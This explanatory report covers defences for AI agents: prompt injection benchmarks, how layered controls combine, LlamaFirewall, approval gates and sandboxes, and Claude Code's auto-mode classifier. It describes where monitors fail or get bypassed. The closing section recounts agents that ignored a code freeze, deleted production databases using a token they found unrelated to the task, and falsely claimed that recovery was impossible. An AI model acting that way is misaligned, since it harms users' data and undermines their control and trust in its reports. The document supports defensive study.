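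OpenAI also reports a test with 1,810 attacks from contests run by the security company Gray Swan. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But contestants wrote these attacks months before Astra's release, so the attacks were not adapted to Astra. OpenAI has retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Gray Swan plans to add new scenarios every quarter to keep its benchmark useful.

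Anthropic's models have also improved. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the card for the previous version, Claude Fable 5, which gives adaptive attacks on coding agents a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. Some current models can therefore resist adaptive attacks well, at least from a particular attacker in a particular setting.

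An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

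An attack's success rate on a single attempt is a poor predictor of its success rate over many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, which is about 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. CAISI's five malicious tasks show the same pattern. Making 25 attempts at each raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas the same assumptions would predict nearly 100%.

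### Whether it helps to raise an attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that a control need not be unbeatable, since most attackers have limited skill, time and money. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, accepting that filters can block unsophisticated attacks. They tested whether the defences could be beaten but did not measure how much effort it took.

The results partly support this reply. In tests by Ma and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, the same six-round attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 28% with PIGuard and 15.4% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues' better-resourced attackers reached 71% against PIGuard and more than 90% against Protect AI. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that the attacker's resources matter.

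However, beating a filter can take little effort. PIGuard had a perfect score, but after six rounds of attack with a rented language model, it failed in more than a quarter of cases. An attacker can also reuse an attack on many targets. Ma and colleagues designed each attack to work on agents handling different requests, and CAISI's attacks also worked in workplaces they had not been developed for.

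When an attack takes many attempts, the defender benefits only if someone notices the failures. A hundred strange emails to the same assistant might trigger an alert, but an attacker who can buy the same product could test emails on a private copy and send only the one that works.

The benefit of a defence also depends on how much an attacker gains from one success. A filter that halves the success rate may be worthwhile for an assistant that sorts newsletters. For an agent that pays invoices, one false payment could cover the cost of hundreds of attempts. A spending limit in the payment system helps there by reducing what the attacker can gain from each success.

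## Experiments that add one layer at a time

Tests of single defences don't measure how much protection several defences provide together. A few researchers have measured this by adding controls one at a time and counting the attacks that still succeed.

### How failure rates combine

If an attack has to get past every layer to succeed, its chance of success is

P(all layers fail) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × …

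This rule always holds, where f₁ is the first layer's failure rate on all attacks, f₂ is the second layer's failure rate on the attacks that the first let through, and f₃ is the third layer's on the attacks that got past both.

Organisations rarely know f₂. Instead, they usually have a rate from a test of the second layer alone, on all attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the condition for multiplying such rates, which is that the layers fail independently. For two layers, this means that knowing an attack got past one does not change the odds that it gets past the other.

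Suppose a filter on an email assistant misses 20 of 100 attacks, and a human reviewer working alone misses 10 of the same 100. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated combined failure rate of 2%. But the filter tends to miss the messages that look most like ordinary business, and those may fool the reviewer too. If the reviewer misses 8 of the 20, the combined failure rate is 8%, four times the estimate, though the reviewer still stops the other 12. Multiplying can also give too high a figure, because an attacker who garbles a message to get it past the filter may make it look strange to a person.

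Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that examine the same attacks:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separately measured failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. ρ is zero if the layers fail independently and rises as they fail together more often. In the email example, ρ is 0.5. The combined failure rate cannot exceed the better layer's own rate, which is 10% in the example.

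Adding layers can increase false denials, because any layer can block a legitimate action. Two layers that each block 5% of legitimate actions together block 5% if they always block the same ones, and 10% if they never do.

### LlamaFirewall's filter and reasoning check

Meta released LlamaFirewall, a free security system for agents, in 2025 and also uses it internally. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three components. PromptGuard 2 is a small model that screens incoming text for known styles of attack. AlignmentCheck, which Meta calls experimental, uses a large language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. CodeShield looks for security flaws in code that the agent writes, and is not part of the combined result below.

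Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel-planning agent that reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an attacker. If the filter misses the instruction, the reasoning check can still stop the agent when it switches from planning a trip to summarising the chat.

Meta tested the components on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that other researchers used to test single defences. *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports the attack success rates in the table's middle column. The last column shows each rate as a fraction of the rate without defences.

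| Defence | Attack success rate | Share of otherwise successful attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 100% |
| Input filter | 7.5% | 43% |
| Reasoning check | 2.9% | 16% |
| Both | 1.75% | 10% |

The last column matters because the agents resisted most attacks without help. Assuming independence, the correct estimate is 17.6% × 0.43 × 0.16, or about 1.2%. Multiplying 7.5% by 2.9% would give 0.2%, which is too low because it counts the agents' own resistance twice.

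The measured rate was 1.75%, above the 1.2% expected if the two controls failed independently, so their failures overlapped somewhat. The reasoning check missed about 23% of the attacks that had got past the filter, compared with 16% of all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If the failures had overlapped completely, the rate would have been 2.9%, the same as with the reasoning check alone. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.16, but this estimate is rough because the gap between 1.2% and 1.75% is only about one attack in 200.

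The filter's value depends on what is already in place. It lowers the attack success rate by 10.1 percentage points when added to an undefended agent, but by only 1.15 points when added to an agent that already has the reasoning check. An organisation that already runs the reasoning check should use the smaller figure when deciding whether to buy the filter.

The protection also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that this share fell from 47.7% to 42.7% with both layers, a loss of about one in ten of the tasks agents would otherwise have finished. The filter alone caused little loss.

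A component can score very differently on different test sets. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, the filter detected 97.5% of attacks in a private Meta dataset, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. On AgentDojo, it prevented only 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Meta's attacks were also not adaptive. *ROPE* (2026) reports that against adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini, the same filter lowered the success rate only from 52.5% to 49.7%. If a filter lets nearly every attack through, the pair protects the agent little better than the reasoning check alone.

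### Whether rules and models miss the same actions

Both of LlamaFirewall's layers depend on a model's judgement. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether a fixed set of rules and a model overlap less than two models do. The test used 1,119 written examples of agent actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. The rule layer matched the text of each action against 174 patterns. Four language models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged the same actions.

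The rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the models missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3% did, or 7 of 560. For two models that each missed 10.5%, the expected figure was 1.1%, but 5.2% got past both, or 29 of 560.

Yang also converts the results into an equivalent number of independent layers. When actions that a control refers to a person are counted as missed, any two models together were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and one model were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

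The overlap in models' failures weakens the case for OWASP's advice to use a judge from a different model family. A different family may remove some shared weaknesses, but in Yang's test failures overlapped significantly in all six pairs of models, including pairs from different companies. Another model, from a third company, gave similar results.

The rules did well partly because some of the test actions had exposed missing rules, which the developers then added. On 189 actions from a set that the rules did not target, the rule layer missed 52.9%, and its failures were about midway between independent of the models' failures and completely overlapping with them. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the controls. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, which leaves only the model to stop it.

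Two models may miss the same action because they share a weakness, or because the action is hard for anyone to judge. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on how it is measured. Switching to another company's model could help with a shared weakness, but would do little about an action whose text doesn't reveal the danger. Catching such an action requires a control that has other information, such as a list of the files the task involves.

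Alotaibi and Ahmed found a further problem when attackers adapt. If researchers develop a separate attack against each defence, they measure each failure rate on different texts. A text that gets past a filter may fail against a model that evaluates meaning, and vice versa, so researchers cannot put these rates directly into the formula for combined layers and have to attack the assembled system instead.

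One study tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, separately and in combination, on Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is fairly easy to manipulate. Wherever the data were precise enough to compare, the combined system let through more attacks than predicted from the single-layer results. It also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the predicted 60%. One reason such predictions can fail is that some safeguards change the text that later ones receive.

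Of the seven layers, five had no measurable effect, while a model that classified prompts and answers cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. The classifier did worse against a second kind of attack, which succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the computing budget. These attacks targeted a chatbot, so the figures do not carry over to agents, but agent systems also need to be tested as a whole.

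### Rules, approvals and a sandbox

Separation of duties is an old accounting principle that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies it with software that sits between an agent and a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action, and a gate with 17 rules allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. An executor carries out only the actions the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the log. Jing assumes an attacker already controls the agent, so the test covers only what happens after the agent proposes an action.

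The benchmark has 313 cases. The main results come from 117 dangerous actions designed to evade the rules, and another 54 cases are normal work.

| Configuration | Disguised dangerous actions that succeeded | Normal tasks wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Rule-based gate | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| Full approval design | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
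| Approval design with byte check | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| Approval design with byte check and sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The gate let through 51 of the 115 actions that succeeded without it (44%). The approval design let through 36 of those 51 (71%), and the sandbox let through 9 of those 36 (25%). Each percentage is a layer's failure rate on the actions that earlier layers had not stopped, so multiplying the three gives the share that got past every layer, 9 of 115 (8%), without assuming that the layers fail independently.

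Only the last two steps each isolate one mechanism. The step from the gate to the full approval design changes several things, including the form in which the agent submits requests, the logging, and what happens when a component breaks, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop from 43.6% to 30.8%. Jing is equally cautious about the step from no control to the gate.

The byte check compares the digital fingerprint of the file about to run with that of the file the gate approved. It made no difference to the disguised actions, because they do not involve a change after approval. But in 31 other cases, the attacker altered something after approval or misused the approval itself. The approval design blocked 19 of these (61.3%) without the check and 28 (90.3%) with it. An organisation that looked only at the main attack success rate would have concluded that the check was useless.

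Jing added the check after a live test in which two of seven altered files ran and deleted a decoy. With the check in place, none of the seven ran. An earlier version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to use an approval more than once. Making each approval valid for a single use raised this to 100%. These results support OWASP's advice to tie an approval to the exact details of an action.

The sandbox produced the largest drop that Jing could attribute to one mechanism. However, the 7.7% comes from a simplified model that predicted what the real sandbox would block. Jing then ran 94 of the actions against the real sandbox, and 66 of them gave a usable test. Five of those 66 (7.6%) took effect. The close match is largely a coincidence, because the model had predicted that five different actions among the 94 would take effect. Three of the five that did take effect deleted files inside the agent's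 own workspace, where it was allowed to make changes. Another got past the sandbox's boundary and deleted a file outside the workspace.

Running the same actions with the protection on and off gives better evidence. When the protection was turned off, 45 of 88 actions went from refused to carried out, and none went the other way. Turning it off also removed an approval step, but that step had accounted for only a few of the refusals.

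All six false denials in the final configuration came from the sandbox. The gate allowed the agent to write to its workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed only the working directory, so the sandbox blocked some tasks that the gate had allowed. An organisation could probably avoid some of these denials by giving both controls the same boundaries. Because the test included only 54 normal tasks, the true rate of false denials could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

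Jing also tested the easiest alternative, instructing a model to get explicit approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of openly dangerous actions and 94.7% of disguised ones.

These two figures overstate how often the models ignored the instruction. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that only the agent was there to answer it. An attentive person would have stopped some of the actions. The same assumption applies to the gate's results, so a good reviewer could improve those too. But the models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same case agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

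Jing designed the system, wrote the benchmark and ran the tests alone, on one computer. The benchmark was set in advance, but Jing then used it to find and repair defects in the software, so the final version was not tested on entirely new cases. The set of attacks was also fixed. The results are good evidence that the byte check and the sandbox address different failures, but other organisations should not expect the same 7.7% rate.

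### How to measure what a control adds

A control's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value in a package. Yang added different controls to groups of three model judges. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the models already caught every dangerous action that these rules newly stopped. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, yet caught a few that all three models had missed.

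A more useful test is therefore to collect the attacks that get past the existing controls and count how many the new one stops. The result can depend on how the tester counts actions that a control refers to a person. When referrals counted as misses, the rule layer added 86 catches across four groups of three models, and a fourth model added 22. When referrals counted as catches, the figures were 31 and 21. Yang reports that this choice reversed five conclusions. Counting referrals as catches makes sense only if a reviewer has the time and information to decide them well.

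The test should also count the legitimate work that a control prevents. In *CT0* (2026), one guard reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 16 to 4 of 64, but it also reduced completed normal tasks from 23 to 13 of 32. Another guard let through a similar number of attacks, 2, but the agent still completed 22 normal tasks.

The obvious way to test a control that is already running is to switch it off and see what changes. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that the components of 16 of 19 layered defences had been measured by removing or isolating them. But "off" is ambiguous when a component handles only the cases that other components send to it. With a human approval stage switched off, for example, the software might either reject everything that would have gone to a person or allow all of it. In the gateway that the researchers tested, switching off one stage changed between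 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what "off" meant.

They recommend a second test that replaces the component with one that always gives the same answer. If rejecting every case works as well as asking a reviewer, the benefit comes from holding the action, not from the reviewer's judgement. The organisation could then save the reviewer's time or use it on cases where judgement makes a difference.

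A control can also add nothing because it never runs. In *Who Guards the Guard?*, Quincozes, Souza and colleagues combined fixed rules with a language model that cleans up the data passing between an agent and its tools. The software called the model only when the data matched suspicious patterns. During development, none of 228 attack runs succeeded against the combination, compared with 36 against the rules alone.

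The researchers then froze the system and wrote 42 new attacks. The same 23 succeeded against both the combination and the rules alone. The new attacks did not match the patterns, so the software never called the model in 744 runs. In the formula for combined layers, the model's failure rate on what the rules let through was 100%. Quincozes and colleagues recommend recording which layers inspected each action, so that operators can see when a layer is idle.

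## Human approval, sandboxing and automated review in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic first relied on human approval, then added an optional sandbox, and in 2026 introduced "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. The company has published failure rates for people and for the reviewing model, which outside researchers have also tested. These results let readers compare the three controls within one product.

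### From approving every action to a sandbox

In Claude Code's original default mode, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before editing a file or running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. By August, the company put the figure at 97%.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped paying attention. Users' settings are better evidence that they were tired of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. Permission to run any Python script, for example, allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all checks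 turned off.

Anthropic had earlier tried to reduce the number of prompts with a sandbox, introduced in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The operating system stops the agent's commands from changing files outside the project folder, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) lets them connect only to approved domains. Each limit depends on the other, because a hijacked agent could send out secret keys it had read if the network were open, or alter the system to escape the network limit if it had open access to files. Commands can run without approval within these limits, and the user decides only on requests to go beyond them. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced prompts by 84%.

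Claude Code now has six permission modes. The sandbox is a separate setting that users can combine with them.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read files, edit files in the project folder and run common file commands |
| Plan | Read files and run exploratory commands that the reviewing model approves; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
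| Auto | Nearly everything, subject to automated review |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no review |

Anthropic designed auto mode for people who would otherwise bypass permissions. It became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic has since made it the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

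### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a fixed order of checks for each action:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or the organisation has written. A rule can block the action, allow it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code it liked.
2. Claude Code allows the agent to read files and to edit most files in the project folder. Edits to sensitive files, including the agent's own settings, still need review.
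3. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a notice and looks for another way to do the task.

Most edits skip the classifier because developers usually keep their code under version control, which lets them inspect and reverse changes later. Reviewing settings files addresses the weakness in Amp, the coding agent that could add commands to its own approved list.

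The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the results of tool calls, which may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at judging whether the agent had overstepped. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

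Without the results, the classifier cannot fully check some of the agent's actions. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few extra facts, such as whether a project contains unsaved work that a command would discard.

A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about suspicious text. An attack must get past the filter, mislead the agent, and produce a tool call that looks acceptable to a classifier that never read the planted text. By default, the agent and the classifier are both Claude models, but OWASP recommends a judge from a different model family.

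The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block when in doubt. The second reviews only the actions the first has blocked, reasoning before it decides, so it can release actions but cannot catch any that the first missed. Anthropic accepted some loss of protection in exchange for far fewer interruptions. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut the false denial rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

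After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can also approve a blocked action or write a rule that always requires a prompt, for example before the agent uploads code. If nobody is available to answer, the action does not run. The prompts after repeated blocks depend on the classifier blocking actions, so the user gets no such prompt when it wrongly allows one.

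Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block code uploads. But it rereads the conversation at every check, so the limit is lost if compaction removes the message, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

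In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of human review and auto mode. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the results to justify the new default.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

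Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. People caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so this kind of human review would add little to auto mode.

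The study also measured approval fatigue. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Some of the decline could be because the people who got through 50 prompts were less careful from the start. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because people approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

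The setting may also explain part of the result. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer working on a live product might read prompts more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier with a long list of forbidden actions. The experiment is good evidence that approving prompts out of habit is a weak control, but it does not measure how well an attentive expert would do or compare how often people and the classifier block legitimate work.

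Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode when working on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review is no worse at preventing them.

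Outside companies' tests of how auto mode handles attacks have had mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic had never received some of the attacks, so the improvement did not come only from recognising known examples.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and the company found that none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without auto mode, so the test could show little benefit from the classifier. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model. Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode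 limits* reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got past auto mode in a small test.

### Where human review seems to work

Users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

The two rates measure different things. A developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have changed their mind, and neither reason has much to do with security. Most individual commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them could be correct. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

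Still, there are good reasons to expect users to review plans better than individual commands. The user sees a plan before the work begins, when they are already thinking about what they want. The plan describes the purpose of the work in ordinary language, whereas a permission prompt may show a long command without explaining why the agent needs it. There are also far fewer plans than commands to review. A developer is better able to judge whether the agent should touch the billing system than to spot a misplaced path in the hundredth command.

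Plan approval cannot replace checks on actions, because the agent may depart from the plan or encounter something unexpected. The two can work together, with a person approving the plan and automated controls checking the actions.

Some customers keep human approval for a small number of important actions. The engineer at Gusto checks each tool call on production systems by hand. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these individual accounts, but they match its advice. It acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and says auto mode should not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

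### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

Anthropic's figure of 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, found a rate well above that range. When Claude Code was given 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

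The requests covered four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files. The goal was always clear, but the requests often did not specify exactly which objects the agent could touch, and permitted and forbidden targets sat side by side. Ji and colleagues say that they tested a different workload and that their result does not contradict Anthropic's figure.

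Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never received. When the expected command was unavailable, the agent often edited the project's files directly, which auto mode allows without review. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the paper's raw counts, in which auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 unauthorised actions and missed 115. Together with the paper's percentages, these counts imply that about 51 of the misses were file edits that skipped the classifier. The classifier reviewed and allowed the other 64, which is 70% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed.

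How the researchers chose the actions explains some of the remaining gap. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the overreach was noticeable. In the independent test, an unauthorised action could differ from an authorised one only in affecting a colleague's files.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of the 24 unauthorised actions it reviewed (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). The other two agents' reviewers missed 93% and 80% of unauthorised actions.

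Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say whose. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the reviewer had no information about this restriction.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, naming the environment, owner and piece of software the task covered. They resubmitted the same recorded actions with and without the sentence. With it, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false denial rate from 42% to 2%. The added information reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter threshold would not have done.

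A stronger reviewing model did not have this effect. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the model had refused every request at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false denials rose from 23 to 134.

The classifier's verdicts also varied. In three runs on the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of its miss rate.

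Clearer requests also improved the agents' own behaviour. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%. But the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some restrictions, and the study did not test incomplete instructions or attackers.

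Anthropic's account of its own misses supports this. The classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, shows that the user's words strongly influence what auto mode allows. Auto mode allowed every tool call tested when the instruction for the call was in the user's own message.

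Another organisation therefore cannot predict its own miss rate from either the 17% or the 81% figure, because the rate depends on how precisely people write their requests and how often permitted and forbidden targets look alike. An organisation can put lasting restrictions in the project's standing instructions, which the classifier reads, and enforce those that must never fail as fixed rules.

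### What the sandbox adds, and what it costs

Clear instructions do not help a reviewer who cannot tell what a command will do. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it does and could also make it delete the source code. A person looking at the approval prompt and a classifier reading the tool call both see only the command. In auto mode, the classifier is instructed to examine scripts that the agent has written, but it does not receive the contents of files that already existed.

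In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this problem with 102 tasks in which an ordinary request ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They used another company's agent, with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they did not test the standard product.

They then replaced the classifier with a system called Caper. It runs each command in a sandbox without network access, gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed, and undoes the command if the model rejects the change. Harm fell to 6.9% with the same agent and reviewing model. In a related test on harmless versions of the tasks, the reviewer wrongly blocked 61.8% without the report and 1.0% with it. None of the hidden tools tried to detect the sandbox and avoid causing harm inside it, as an attacker's tool might.

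Caper uses a sandbox to give the reviewer evidence, whereas Claude Code's own sandbox sets a limit that applies whether or not anyone recognises the danger. If a build script tries to send passwords to an unknown server, the connection fails even if the user and the classifier both approved the command. The limit also covers any program the command starts, and it stays the same however many commands have run.

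A sandbox would not have stopped the harm in Wu and colleagues' tests, however, because the agent needs permission to change files in its own project. Like other permissions, a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing access that the organisation has allowed. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a production database, and a sandbox that permitted access to that database would not have stopped it.

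The network limit has a similar gap. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks the server's name but does not look inside encrypted traffic, so data could still leave through an approved site that accepts uploads. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic has revised some of its designs because of failures along permitted network routes.

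Users may also overestimate what the sandbox covers. It restricts shell commands but not the agent's other tools. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* calls the belief that it restricts everything the most common mistake. Anthropic says that the sandbox is not sufficient by itself for unattended work. A container or virtual machine around the whole agent gives broader protection for such runs.

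The main drawback of a sandbox is maintenance. Someone has to decide which folders and domains each project needs, and update the list when the agent gets a new tool. Tasks that need other parts of the computer or an unlisted server will fail or require a person's approval. If the team responds by approving broad domains or turning the sandbox off, it loses much of the protection.

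## Coding agents that deleted production data with no attacker involved

A coding agent can destroy live data without being attacked, using access that someone gave it or left where it could use it. In July 2025, an agent on the software-building platform Replit deleted a customer's live database. In April 2026, an agent running in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. Both agents had been given written instructions that should have prevented the deletion, but nothing outside the model enforced them.

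### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, was using it to build an app that held data on executives and companies. By the ninth day, he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent ran database commands anyway and deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

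The agent didn't have to get around any access control. According to SaaStr, testing and live use shared a single database, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent could change it directly. It ran the destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried to impose the freeze again two days later and the agent broke it almost immediately.

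The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback, and it worked. The Stack quotes Replit documentation saying that rollbacks included database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about rollbacks.

NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began giving each app separate test and live databases, and announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

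Replit now says that its agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because when a user publishes an app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the live database that the agent made to the test database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm that it is a rename, the data in that column is lost.

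### PocketOS, April 2026

Car rental companies use PocketOS to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April, a coding agent deleted the company's production data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it came across a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting provider Railway.

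To do this, the agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the service commands. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups that Railway kept with the volume were gone.

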